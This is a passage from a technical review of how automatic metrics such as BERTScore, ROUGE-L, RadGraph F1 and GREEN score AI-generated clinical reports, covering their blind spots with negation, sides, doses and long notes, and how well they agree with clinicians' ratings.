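3. Calculate the cosine similarity between each reference token and each generated token. This measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and it is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction.
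4. Match each token with the most similar token in the other text. Several tokens can share the same match, which is why this is known as greedy matching.
5. Average the similarities of these matches.

For a reference with m tokens and a generated text with n:

Recall = (sum of each reference token's highest similarity) / m

Precision = (sum of each generated token's highest similarity) / n

F combines the two in the same way as for ROUGE-L.

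In the report about "minor left sided pleural fluid", the encoder would probably place "minor" close to "small" and "fluid" close to "effusion", so BERTScore would capture similarities that ROUGE-L misses. The second finding is harder to match because "no pneumothorax" and "lung fully expanded" mean much the same thing as phrases, but BERTScore matches tokens one at a time. "No" has no real counterpart in the other report, so BERTScore pairs it with the closest token available.

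Two optional adjustments can change the result. The first gives rare tokens more weight:

Weight of a token = −log(share of references that contain it)

BERTScore has an option to give more weight to words that appear in fewer of the reference texts. Zhang and colleagues found that this sometimes helped slightly and sometimes didn't. On radiology reports, it could make the treatment of negation worse. If 950 of 1,000 reference reports contain the word "no", its weight is 0.05, while a word that appears in only ten of them has a weight of 4.6, about 90 times as much. The word "no" would then barely affect the score, even where it is the only difference between ruling out a collapsed lung and reporting one.

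The second adjustment rescales the scores:

Rescaled score = (score − b) / (1 − b)

Here b is the average score of a million pairs of unrelated sentences, so a rescaled score near zero means that a text is about as similar to its reference as a random sentence is.

Researchers also have to choose an encoder and one of its layers, since each layer produces a different set of vectors. Zhang and colleagues tested twelve encoders and recommended a large version of RoBERTa for English. They chose the layer that worked best on machine translation, so a different layer may work better on hospital notes.

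The software prints a code that records these choices. The instructions for *bert-score 0.3.13* give the example "roberta-large_L17_no-idf_version=0.3.0(hug_trans=2.3.0)", which identifies the encoder, layer 17, the absence of rarity weights and the software versions. Without this information, a reader can't safely compare two papers' BERTScores.

### Why most scores look high

A cosine can range from −1 to 1, but most BERTScores fall within a much narrower range. The developers acknowledge on BERTScore's PyPI page that good and bad texts get very similar scores when the encoder is RoBERTa. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the cause is how these encoders arrange their vectors. If the vectors of even unrelated tokens point in broadly the same direction, their cosines will be high. Greedy matching raises the scores further because it picks the best match for every token, and most English texts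 share commas, full stops and words such as "the".

Palau, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, tested models that write reports from scans of the lower spine. These are some of their results on one dataset, for models that received a single image of the same type:

| Model | BERTScore | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 91.60 | 16.40 |
| ChatGPT-5.0 | 91.11 | 11.58 |
| MAIRA-2 | 89.73 | 7.48 |
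| VILA-M3 3B | 88.90 | 4.84 |
| BiomedGPT, base version | 88.50 | 10.43 |
| BiomedGPT, largest version | 47.93 | 4.73 |

MAIRA-2 scores within two points of the best model, but its sample report on a spine scan begins by describing clear lungs and a normal-sized heart. The model was designed for chest X-rays, and most of the sample report would fit an ordinary one.

The leading models, which scored above 91 on BERTScore, could write a convincing spine report but were barely better than chance at locating the damage. In a separate test, Palau and colleagues asked models which discs in the spine had a given problem. The models' balanced accuracy (macro recall over affected and healthy discs) was 50% to 57%, while random guessing would score 50%.

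Medical summaries also get closely spaced scores. *Afrispeech-Dialog* (Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on summarising simulated doctor-patient consultations in Nigeria. The models' BERTScores ranged from 85.6 to 91.3, while clinical experts rated eight of the models between 43% and 70%.

Rescaling makes such differences easier to see. If b were 0.83, MedGemma's 91.60 would become 51 and MAIRA-2's 89.73 would become 40, widening the gap from about 2 points to 11. But because the formula is linear, it doesn't change the ranking or make the gap more reliable. A rescaled 51 and an unscaled 92 can describe the same reports, which is another reason to check the settings before comparing papers. The scores of 63 to 72 on ACI-Bench probably reflect different settings too, and they aren't evidence that those notes were worse than the spine reports.

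### Negation, sides and doses

Encoders such as BERT learn by predicting hidden words, so they tend to give similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, including many opposites. For example, both "left" and "right" fit in "There is a small effusion on the ___ side". "Increased" and "decreased" also appear in similar contexts, as do "mild" and "severe".

BERTScore has a related weakness with negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a test in which BERT completed a sentence by naming the category that something belongs to. It named the correct category, but gave the same answer after the researcher added "not", which made the sentence false. In another test, negated sentences kept relatively high BERTScores, while other kinds of changes lowered them. BERT did better after researchers trained it on negation, so an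 encoder can learn the distinction, but ordinary BERTScore doesn't include that training.

Matching tokens separately makes this worse. If a report reads "no effusion, small pneumothorax" and the reference reads "small effusion, no pneumothorax", every word in one also appears in the other. The score won't be perfect, because the vectors change somewhat with context, but the formula doesn't check which finding "no" applies to.

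Zhang and colleagues tested a similar problem with sentence pairs made by swapping words, such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". They measured how often each metric scored a true paraphrase higher than a pair with different meanings. BERTScore did so 68.5% of the time and ROUGE-L 53.6%, where guessing would give 50%. On ordinary question pairs, the figures were 76.1% and 74.0%. BERTScore therefore handles word order better than ROUGE-L, but it still got almost a third of the swapped-word comparisons wrong.

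Changing a number can have even less effect. In one example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), changing "seven" coworkers to "eight" raised the BERTScore by 0.28%. The researchers were searching for changes that would fool the metric, so this is not a typical result, but it shows that a wrong number does not always lower the score. The same could happen with a wrong dose, such as 50 mg instead of 5 mg, because both fit the same sentences.

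The length of a note reduces the effect further. In a note of 200 tokens, even a large drop of 0.5 in one reference token's best similarity would lower recall by only about 0.0025 (0.5/200). Long medical words can also outweigh short ones. BERT splits "acetyltransferase" into seven pieces, so the word would have seven times the weight of "no".

### Tests with deliberate errors

Palau and colleagues measured these effects on spine reports by making controlled changes to the reference texts:

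| Change | Example | Drop in BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Headers or repeated sentences | A standard heading at the start | 11.5% |
| Paraphrase | "Disc bulge" becomes "disc protrusion" | 6.6% |
| Negation | "Disc herniation is present" becomes "no disc herniation is present" | 6.6% |
| Different medical term | "Disc herniation" becomes "disc bulge" | 5.5% |
| Wrong level of the spine | "L4-L5" becomes "L2-L3" | 5.3% |

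Reversing a diagnosis lowered BERTScore no more than paraphrasing it did, and changing which part of the spine was damaged lowered it less. Adding a heading or repeating sentences lowered the score about twice as much as either error, though these edits also changed more of the text. BERTScore seems to depend more on how much of the wording changes than on whether the change matters for the patient.

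The results for paraphrases and medical terms are harder to interpret than those for negation and location, because some changes are mislabeled as harmless or harmful. Spine specialists usually treat a protrusion as a type of herniation and a bulge as something milder, so the example of a harmless paraphrase changes the diagnosis. The changes listed as harmful include replacing "stenosis" with "narrowing", which means almost the same thing.

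*CTest-Metric* (2026) reports a similar test on CT scan reports. When the researchers inserted several errors, BERTScore fell by only 0.02. F1-RadGraph, which compares the findings in the two reports, fell by 0.40, and GREEN, which uses a language model to look for errors, fell by 0.61. With only one error, F1-RadGraph and GREEN fell by just 0.08 to 0.09.

The raw drops somewhat exaggerate BERTScore's disadvantage, because a two-point drop is a noticeable part of the range if most models score within a few points of each other. A fairer comparison would divide each drop by the usual gap between good and bad reports on that metric. Readers would still need to know how much BERTScore varies between equally accurate reports, because a change of writing style could easily produce a gap of the same size.

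In a less artificial test, Sanni and colleagues had models summarise consultations from both human and machine transcripts. The speech recogniser's error rate on medical conversations was about 24%. With the machine transcripts, BERTScore rose for six of the nine models, fell for two and stayed the same for one. A language model that checked the summaries against the human transcripts gave lower scores to seven of the nine. The test used only 20 medical conversations, so some of these changes could be due to chance, but BERTScore did not generally fall when the transcripts were worse.

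Tests outside medicine support the same conclusion. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) examined translation errors that change a text's sentiment, and concluded that BERTScore doesn't adequately penalize replacing a word with its opposite. For one group of translations, the average scores of texts without such errors and texts with serious ones differed by about 8 points.

### The end of a long note

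The usual BERTScore encoders read at most 512 tokens, and the software cuts off the rest without lowering the score. Clinical text often has more tokens than words, so the limit may come after 300 or 400 words. That is enough for most X-ray reports but not for many discharge summaries.

The text that BERTScore cuts off after 512 tokens can be the most important part for the patient. A discharge summary often ends with the medication list and follow-up appointments. If a reference has 1,500 tokens, BERTScore leaves about two thirds of it unscored, and a model could omit every drug on the list without lowering its score. The cutoff can also cause BERTScore to compare different parts of the two texts. If a model writes a long introduction, the first 512 tokens of its summary may cover only the patient's history, while the first 512 tokens of the reference also cover treatment.

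Researchers can avoid the cut-off by scoring each section separately, which also stops a word in the medication list from matching one in the family history. They could also use an encoder that reads longer texts, but one wrong token would then have even less weight in the score. Each token would also have more possible matches, which tends to raise the scores of long texts whether or not they are accurate.

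ROUGE-L has no such limit, so it includes the end of the note. On long texts, however, part of the shared sequence will be common words such as "the", "was" and "with", which appear in the same order by chance.

### Whether a clinical encoder would help

An encoder trained on medical text should better match "dyspnoea" with "shortness of breath". If its vocabulary includes more medical words, it will also split fewer of them into pieces, so long drug names will no longer count several times. Both changes would probably make BERTScore fairer to a model that words its findings differently from the radiologist.

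Training on clinical notes seems less likely to improve how BERTScore handles negation or left and right. "Left" and "right" appear in the same contexts in hospital notes, as they do in ordinary English, so training the encoder to predict hidden words in more notes won't necessarily separate them. Training it to recognise contradictions seems more promising. A new encoder also needs its own baseline for rescaling, and its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Anyone who proposes a clinical version should repeat the tests with deliberate errors, because better matching of paraphrases could hide a continuing failure to detect wrong diagnoses.

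*Clinical BERTScore* (2023) keeps the matching method but gives special importance to words on a list of medical terms. The researchers designed it to evaluate speech recognition in clinics, and its mistakes are informative:

- "Longitudinal" wasn't on the list, so the metric preferred a transcript that turned "longitudinal extent" into "long eternal extent".
- "Vessels" was on the list but "feeding" wasn't, so it preferred a transcript that turned "feeding vessels" into "seeding vessels".
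- It failed to penalise a transcript that changed "another 1 to 2 cc" to "another 1 2 to cc", because every word still had a match.

A longer list can fix the first error. The other two come from scoring each word separately, even though its importance depends on the words around it. Adding "no" and every number to the list would give these words more weight, but the metric still wouldn't connect them to the right finding or drug.

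### What the metrics are good for

Developers can run either metric after every change to a model, whereas asking clinicians to review the output each time would be impractical. ROUGE-L runs on an ordinary computer. BERTScore usually needs a graphics processor, but Zhang and colleagues scored 2,998 translated sentences in 15.6 seconds on a gaming card, compared with 5.4 seconds for BLEU.

The scores are also repeatable. Anyone with the same texts, software and settings should get the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. *References Matter* (2025) lists reproducibility among the reasons such metrics remain popular, along with simplicity, low computing needs and ease of adaptation to other languages.

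BERTScore is useful for detecting complete failures. The largest version of BiomedGPT averaged between 22 and 52 in four of the settings that Palau and colleagues tested, whereas even reports that merely mention the lungs usually score close to 90. Many of its outputs were probably empty or meaningless. ROUGE-L was less useful for detecting failure on the spine dataset above, where the failing model scored 4.73, only slightly below VILA-M3 3B at 4.84. In the translation study, nonsense scored much lower than other kinds of errors on all three metrics.

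These advantages help explain why the metrics are so common. In *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) reviewed 113 studies from 2018 to 2024. Of these, 74 used some version of ROUGE, 20 used BERTScore, and only 36 asked people to rate the texts on a scale. Palau and colleagues still reported both metrics in August 2026, in the same paper that described the metrics' weaknesses.

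ROUGE-L and BERTScore are a poor choice when the task depends on a few words. *MedErrBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models find and correct mistakes in clinical text, includes both among its main metrics. Suppose a 15-word sentence names the wrong drug, and the reference changes only that word. A model that returns the sentence unchanged still gets a ROUGE-L of 14/15, or 0.93. Scoring the uncorrected sentences as a baseline would show how much of a model's score comes from copying, and checking only the words that should have changed would show whether it fixed the mistake.

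## How far text-similarity scores agree with clinicians

Tests with deliberate errors show what ROUGE-L and BERTScore can miss, but not how often this matters in ordinary model output. To study that, researchers have clinicians or other trained readers rate a set of outputs, then check how well the ratings agree with the metric's scores for the same outputs. Agreement ranges from none to fairly strong, depending on the task and what the raters judged.

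### How to test a metric

Most studies report a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while Spearman's rank correlation compares only their order. For n items without ties, Spearman's formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Identical orders give 1 and exactly opposite orders give −1.

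Other studies use the intraclass correlation (ICC), a measure of agreement between raters on which 1 is perfect. The version in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* treats the metric as one rater and the clinicians' average as the other:

ICC = (MS(outputs) − MS(error)) / MS(outputs)

MS(outputs) measures how much the scores vary between outputs, and MS(error) measures how much the two raters disagree about individual outputs. The team first rescaled each rater's scores to the same average and spread, so a metric is not penalized for always scoring too high.

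This version of the ICC measures the reliability of two raters' combined score, so it is higher than the ordinary correlation r between them. If both sets of scores have the same spread, ICC = 2r / (1 + r), and an ICC of 0.47 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. An ICC from one paper therefore isn't comparable with a correlation from another.

Ranking models is also a different job from ranking single outputs. In this invented example, two models each write two notes:

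| Note | Clinicians' rating | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, first note | 3 | 0.40 |
| Model A, second note | 4 | 0.45 |
| Model B, first note | 4 | 0.25 |
| Model B, second note | 5 | 0.30 |

Within each model, the better note has the higher ROUGE-L score. But the clinicians rate model B higher, by 4.5 to 3.5, while model A scores much higher on ROUGE-L. This could happen if model A had learned the style of the references. Scoring more notes wouldn't remove a bias towards one model's style. It would average out random errors, which is why a metric that is nearly useless for single notes can still rank models correctly over a thousand of them.

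### Ranking models

Chen and colleagues found a real case much like the invented one. ROUGE-L put a fine-tuned BART model far ahead of GPT-4 at summarising PubMed articles. Two healthcare professionals then rated summaries of 50 articles on a scale of 1 to 5. The large language models worked without examples:

| Model | ROUGE-L | Accuracy | Completeness | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.43 | 4.76 | 4.02 | 4.05 |
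| GPT-4 | 0.24 | 4.83 | 3.57 | 4.73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 4.79 | 3.61 | 4.66 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.12 | 3.42 | 2.20 | 2.53 |

(The paper also gives GPT-3.5's readability as 3.57, but only 4.66 fits its statement that GPT-3.5 was significantly more readable than BART.)

ROUGE-L correctly ranked LLaMA 2 last. It scored BART nearly twice as high as GPT-4, but BART did better only on completeness. BART's summary was more complete than GPT-4's for 22 articles and less complete for nine. GPT-4's summary was more readable for 34 articles and BART's for only one, and the two models were about equally accurate.

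Similarity scores did worse on summaries that combine several studies. Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations*, examined six fine-tuned models that read the abstracts cited in a Cochrane review, a systematic review of medical evidence, and wrote its conclusion. Two annotators with undergraduate biomedical training checked whether each summary matched the reference on the patients, the treatment and the outcome. Five people who knew the field of biomedical language processing also compared pairs of summaries. Only one of the five had biomedical training, so this isn't strictly a test against clinicians. The six models ranked as follows, with 1 the best:

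| Model | ROUGE | BERTScore | Match on patients, treatment and outcome | Preferred in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITTC-1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| ITTC-2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| BART-large | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| LED-base-16k | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| BART | 6 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| SciSpace | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

SciSpace ranked first on BERTScore and last with the human raters. By the formula above, the correlation with the raters' preferences is 0.03 for ROUGE (an average of three versions) and −0.20 for BERTScore. The correlation with the ranking for patients, treatment and outcome is −0.66 for ROUGE and −0.77 for BERTScore.

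Wang and colleagues describe some of these rankings as anti-correlated, but six models are too few to establish that. With so few, a correlation as far from zero as −0.77 would occur by chance about one time in ten. The preference ranking was also unstable. When the team resampled the raters' choices, the new rankings had an average correlation of only 0.72 with the original. The metrics failed to reproduce the human ranking, but the results don't show that a higher score reliably means a worse model.

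In *When Reasoning Hurts* (Faisal, 2026), three models wrote visit notes from 326 conversations, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and with and without a sample note in the prompt. The study averaged seven similarity metrics to reduce the influence of any single one. These included BERTScore, a similar score from an encoder trained on clinical notes, and three versions of ROUGE. Two language models also graded the notes from 1 to 5. No clinicians took part, so the study shows only whether similarity scores and model graders agree with each other.

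The largest change, which came from turning on reasoning in GPT-5.4, lowered both the similarity score and the grades. Average similarity fell from 0.515 to 0.454, while grades fell from 4.10 to 3.28 with one grader and from 4.70 to 3.62 with the other. The confidence interval for the similarity score also became about four times as wide, which suggests that some notes were very poor while others were still fine.

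Similarity scores and graders' marks moved in opposite directions when a sample note was added. The similarity score of Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, rose from 0.498 to 0.517, which put it third among the 12 combinations of model and settings. Both graders gave it slightly lower marks than before and ranked it tenth. The sample came from the same dataset as the test conversation, so it probably brought the model's wording closer to that of the reference notes without making its notes more accurate. Averaging the seven metrics can't remove this bias, because they all measure resemblance to the reference.

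BERTScore also has very little influence on the average, because its scores barely vary. When GPT-5.4 used reasoning, BERTScore fell by 0.012, while ROUGE-1, which counts shared words, fell by 0.101. BERTScore therefore accounts for only about 3% of the drop in the average.

### Finding the bad outputs

To flag poor notes, a hospital needs a metric that is reliable for individual outputs. Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore was reliable in this way on the Cochrane summaries. Across 597 summaries, their correlations with every quality the annotators judged were between −0.04 and 0.04. These qualities included fluency and whether the summary gave the right direction of effect (for example, that a treatment helped). With that many summaries, the margin of error is only about 0.08.

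The annotators agreed only 36% of the time on whether outcomes matched, but 90% of the time on the direction of an effect. ROUGE's correlation with getting the direction right was still just 0.007, so unreliable ratings can't fully explain why the scores track the annotators' judgments so poorly. One likely reason is that the models relied on stock phrases. Some seven-word sequences appeared in up to 70% of a model's summaries, and phrases such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use" can match the reference's wording even when the rest of the conclusion is wrong.

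*Leveraging Hierarchical Organization for Medical Multi-document Summarization* (2025) also found limited agreement between automated metrics and human judgments.

The metrics were much more useful for visit notes and radiology summaries. Ben Abacha, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of Evaluation Metrics for Automated Medical Note Generation*, had annotators with a medical background split each generated text and its reference into single facts. The annotators then counted the facts that were correct, incorrect, invented or missing. From these counts, the team calculated an F1 score for facts and the rates of invention and omission. A good metric should have a high positive correlation with the first and strong negative correlations with the other two:

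| Dataset | Texts | Metric | F1 for facts | Invented facts | Omitted facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTS-Dialog, parts of visit notes | 400 | ROUGE-L | 0.38 | −0.08 | −0.41 |
| | | BERTScore | 0.45 | −0.08 | −0.56 |
| MEDIQA-RRS, radiology summaries | 182 | ROUGE-L | 0.44 | −0.29 | −0.69 |
| | | BERTScore | 0.38 | −0.30 | −0.64 |
| Consult-Facts, visit notes | 54 | ROUGE-L | 0.78 | −0.56 | −0.79 |
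| | | BERTScore | 0.74 | −0.49 | −0.79 |

On all three datasets, both metrics were better at detecting omissions than inventions. This may be because leaving out a fact usually removes several words that could have matched, while an invented fact may add only a few. On MTS-Dialog, where an invented drug or symptom could be a serious error, the scores had almost no relationship with inventions. The BERTScore encoder was trained on natural language inference, but this didn't give BERTScore a clear advantage over ROUGE-L.

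The high correlations on Consult-Facts probably make the metrics look better than they are. Ben Abacha and colleagues note that the references in this collection began as drafts from summarisation models. If a person mainly corrects errors in a draft, most differences between the draft and the finished reference are corrections, so a similarity score comes close to counting errors. A reference that a doctor writes from scratch also differs from a model's summary in ways unrelated to errors.

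The team also examined thousands of note sections from the larger collection that Consult-Facts came from, where ROUGE-L's correlations with inventions and omissions were only −0.11 to −0.38. Annotators marked wrong or missing phrases in these sections instead of listing facts, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are another reason not to expect a correlation of 0.78 elsewhere.

The choice between precision, recall and F-score also mattered. On MTS-Dialog, the models' summaries averaged 15 words and the references 36, so omissions were the main problem. ROUGE-L recall had a correlation of 0.51 with the F1 for facts, compared with −0.05 for ROUGE-L precision. Recall is a reasonable choice for such short summaries, as long as something else checks for invented content, because recall's correlation with that was only 0.02.

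### MedHELM's 56 outputs

Bedi, Cui and colleagues tested ROUGE-L and BERTScore mainly to justify replacing them with a jury of three language models. They recruited 20 clinicians to rate 56 outputs for accuracy, completeness and clarity, with at least two clinicians for each output. Of these outputs, 31 were visit notes from ACI-Bench and 25 were answers to patients' questions from MEDIQA. The table gives the ICC with the clinicians' ratings, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals:

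| | All outputs | Visit notes | Patients' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury | 0.47 (0.10 to 0.69) | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BERTScore | 0.44 (0.05 to 0.67) | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.36 (0 to 0.63) | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Clinicians with each other | 0.43 (0.30 to 0.59) | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The team concludes that the jury notably outperformed both metrics, but its lead over BERTScore is 0.03, and the intervals are so wide that the true order could easily be different. ROUGE-L did better than the jury on visit notes, and BERTScore did better than it on patients' questions. With 31 and 25 outputs, those differences could also be due to chance.

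The output-by-output results are similarly close. The jury did substantially better than the automatic metrics on 18 or 19 of the 56 outputs (32% to 34%), and the metrics did substantially better on 15 or 16 (27% to 29%). The team acknowledges that the two approaches have complementary strengths, which describes the results more fairly than the claim that the jury outperformed the metrics.

The jury's agreement with clinicians (an ICC of 0.47) is also slightly higher than the clinicians' agreement with each other (0.43), but the two figures are not directly comparable. The jury was compared with an average of clinicians, which cancels out some individual differences, while each clinician was compared with one other clinician. If two clinicians have an ICC of 0.43 with each other, a third would be expected to reach about 0.5 against their average. By that standard, the jury did about as well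 as a clinician or slightly worse, although Bedi, Cui and colleagues present its result as beating clinician agreement.

The test shows only that 56 outputs are too few to establish that the jury is better than BERTScore. BERTScore could still be a poor measure of medical accuracy. The clinicians' scores averaged accuracy with completeness and clarity, so a clear, thorough note with one dangerous mistake could still get a good rating.

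### Dangerous errors in radiology reports

An average rating can hide a single serious error, so radiology researchers often count errors instead. ReXVal, a dataset that Yu and colleagues released in 2023, contains 50 chest X-ray reports, each with four alternative reports. Six radiologists counted the errors in each alternative, in categories such as false findings, omissions and wrong locations, and marked each error as clinically significant or not. Developers of newer metrics often test how well their scores correlate with these counts.

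Li, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReEvalMed* that a high correlation with the ReXVal counts is not enough, because the radiologists often disagreed. The average correlation between two radiologists ranged from 0.12 to 0.55 for significant errors and from −0.06 to 0.32 for minor ones, depending on the category and the set of reports.

The objection is weaker for counts that combine all six radiologists. If r is the average correlation between two raters, the reliability of the average of k raters is:

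Reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For six radiologists, this gives 0.80 when r = 0.4, which is good enough for testing a metric. But it gives only 0.45 when r = 0.12, so the objection still holds for the categories where radiologists agree least.

Another limitation is that Yu and colleagues retrieved the alternative reports using metrics such as BERTScore, so each report closely matched the reference by at least one metric. The set therefore contains few of the very poor matches that are easiest to identify with a metric.

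To test metrics more directly, Li and colleagues built 400 pairs of reports. A language model rewrote each reference with one change, and clinicians checked the results. Half of the changes were dangerous, such as turning a 3 cm mass into an 8 cm one, and half were harmless, such as replacing "mass" with "lesion". A good metric should give the harmless versions higher scores, but both metrics did the opposite:

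| Metric | Dangerous errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 87.9 | 66.0 |
| BERTScore | 97.3 | 93.0 |

BERTScore averaged 99.5 for reports that gave a wrong location and 99.1 for those with a wrong size or distance.

The reversal partly results from how the team built the pairs. They kept most of the surrounding report when they added a dangerous error, but often cut the text down to the changed passage when the change was harmless. Both metrics penalise a changed word less in a longer text, so the extra text raised the scores of the reports with dangerous errors. A fairer test would make both kinds of change in the same full report. Even without the comparison, the scores for dangerous errors are worrying, because real reports also tend to contain one wrong detail surrounded by correct text.

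A smaller test with five levels of severity had a similar problem. All the metrics scored reports with one significant error higher than reports with minor factual slips. But the slips again involved more rewording, and there were only four reports at each level.

### Why the results differ

How well the scores agree with clinicians depends partly on how much freedom the writer has. A radiology summary has a few expected findings and fairly standard wording, so a missing word often means a missing finding. The conclusion of a Cochrane review depends on weighing conflicting studies, and changing "reduces" to "may not reduce" can reverse it while leaving most of the words the same.

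A metric's correlation with clinicians' ratings also depends on how much the notes vary in quality. A metric with a correlation of 0.7 on a mixture of good and bad notes would have a correlation of about 0.44 on notes whose quality varies half as much, even if its errors stayed the same size. The outputs of leading models are usually all fairly good, so a validation study that includes weak models will make a metric look more useful for comparing leading models than it is.

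Disagreement among clinicians also limits how closely a metric can match their ratings. In MedHELM, the clinicians' ICC of 0.43 implies that even a perfect measure of quality would correlate at only about 0.65 with the average of two clinicians' ratings. A low correlation can therefore come from a bad metric, unreliable ratings or both. Adding raters helps to distinguish these causes.

Better references can also raise agreement with clinicians, as Savkov and colleagues' fuller checklist did for ROUGE-L. Moramarco and colleagues scored consultation notes against several kinds of reference, including edited notes, and used both the average and the highest score. Taking the highest score means a good note needs to resemble only one acceptable version.

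Finally, the studies differed in what they asked people to do. Moramarco and colleagues compared 18 metrics with the number of errors and omissions in each note, and with the time clinicians took to correct it. Correction time may not reflect harm, because a wrong dose takes seconds to fix but could be far more harmful than bad wording in an accurate note, which could take a long time to edit. In the Cochrane study, raters chose the summary that better reflected the content of the reference. This task should have favoured metrics that compare a text with its reference, which makes their failure there more striking.

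### When a similarity score is informative

A large drop in ROUGE-L or BERTScore is worth investigating, especially if a developer changed one setting and kept the prompt, references and output format the same. GPT-5.4's drop with reasoning is a good example. The scores can also help find omissions in short summaries, where recall is more useful than precision.

Text-similarity scores could be useful in hospitals where clinicians edit a model's drafts. Scoring each draft against the final version gives a quick estimate of how much the clinician changed, although it doesn't show whether the changes were important or whether the clinician missed an error.

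Similarity scores are a poor basis for choosing between a fine-tuned model and a prompted one, or for deciding whether an individual report is safe.

For any other use, a benchmark's designers should test the metric on their own task, with outputs from the models they want to compare. They would probably need several hundred rated outputs to show that one metric is slightly better than another, because with only 100, a correlation of 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5.

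## Clinical-fact metrics, rubrics and model graders

ROUGE-L and BERTScore compare wording, but a dangerous mistake in a report may be a single word. Researchers have therefore tried comparing the medical findings in two texts, scoring answers against physicians' checklists, and asking language models to grade text much as a clinician would. All of these methods use a second model to read the text, so that model's mistakes also affect the score.

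### Comparing findings instead of words

Most metrics that compare findings were designed for chest X-ray reports. CheXbert, which Smit and colleagues developed in 2020, is a BERT model that labels 14 observations in a report, such as pleural effusion, pneumothorax and fracture, as present, absent, uncertain or not mentioned. To calculate CheXbert F1, researchers run the model on the generated and reference reports and compare which observations it labels as present.

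RadGraph extracts more detail by labeling words as anatomy or observations, marking each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and recording how the words relate. In "small left pleural effusion", for example, "small" modifies "effusion". The version of RadGraph F1 by Yu and colleagues averages an F1 for entities and an F1 for relations. An entity matches only if the word and its label agree, and a relation matches only if its type and both of its entities agree.

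GREEN, which Ostmeier and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a language model to compare the reports. The model lists the matching findings and counts the clinically significant errors, including false findings, omissions, wrong locations and wrong severity:

GREEN = matching findings / (matching findings + significant errors)

If no findings match, the score is 0.

Take the earlier reference, "small left pleural effusion, no pneumothorax". RadGraph should find five entities in it, with "pneumothorax" marked absent, and three relations. If every extractor reads the sentences correctly, three faulty reports would get roughly these scores:

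| Generated report | ROUGE-L | CheXbert F1 | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No pleural effusion, small left pneumothorax" | 0.50 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| "Small left pleural effusion and pneumothorax" | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| "Small right pleural effusion, no pneumothorax" | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.50 |

The first report reverses both findings. Three of its five entities still match ("small", "left" and "pleural"), so its entity F1 is 0.60. None of the relations match, because "effusion" is absent and the other words describe the pneumothorax. The average of the entity and relation scores is 0.30, so all three newer metrics penalise the reversal more than ROUGE-L does.

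They do less well on the other two reports. CheXbert F1 gives a perfect score to the report that puts the effusion on the wrong side, because the form has no entry for left or right. RadGraph F1 gives the report with an invented pneumothorax 0.90, higher than that report's ROUGE-L score, because the four correct words about the effusion and their relations outweigh one wrong label. GREEN penalises both errors, but it counts every significant error equally, whether it would delay treatment by a day or kill the patient.

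A single error also lowers the score less in a longer report. In the CT study described earlier, RadGraph F1 and GREEN fell sharply after several inserted errors but only slightly after one. Developers usually test such metrics against radiologists' error counts, a test that ReEvalMed considers insufficient.

RadGraph F1 has trouble with synonyms such as "fluid" and "effusion". RaTEScore, another 2024 metric, combines entity extraction with BERTScore-style matching. It extracts medical entities, classifies each as anatomy, an abnormality, a disease or the absence of one of these, and turns each into a vector with a model trained on medical synonyms. It then pairs each entity with the most similar one in the other report and lowers the pair's score if the types differ, as when a finding is present in one report and ruled out in the other. This should help with paraphrases and negation. But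 "left lower lobe" and "right lower lobe" probably have similar vectors, so naming the wrong side may lower the score only slightly.

### What the extractors miss

CheXbert's form has no entry for a slipped disc or a tumour's grade, and RadGraph's training reports were also from chest X-rays. *Sage-Med* (2026) introduces a model for medical images and text and tests it on more than 40 types of imaging, including pathology slides and MRI. A chest X-ray metric would be useless or untested for most of them. RaTEScore's training data covers more kinds of scan, but it is still a radiology metric. For visit notes, Yim and colleagues' F1 for medical concepts works similarly, and it correctly scored GPT-4's notes above notes for the wrong patient.

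Extractor errors also lower the scores of good reports. Suppose a generated report contains every finding in the reference in different words, and the extractor recognises 90% of the findings in each report. If its omissions are independent, 81% of the findings will appear in both extracted lists. That is 90% of each list, so a perfect report scores 0.90. If the model had copied the reference word for word, the extractor would have made the same omissions in both reports and the score would be 1.00. A metric designed to ignore wording can therefore still favour a model that has learned the radiologists' style.

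Normal scans cause another problem. One radiologist might write "lungs clear", while another rules out effusion, pneumothorax and consolidation by name. Both reports could be correct, but RadGraph would find almost no overlap between them. A benchmark with many normal scans should report the scores for those scans separately.

### HealthBench's rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria for one particular question, so grading with it doesn't require a reference text. The best-known medical example is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. The model being tested writes the next reply in each of 5,000 health conversations. Warner and colleagues note that a language model generated most of these conversations from situations that physicians had listed. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark with a similar design, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria, with a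 median of 11 per conversation.

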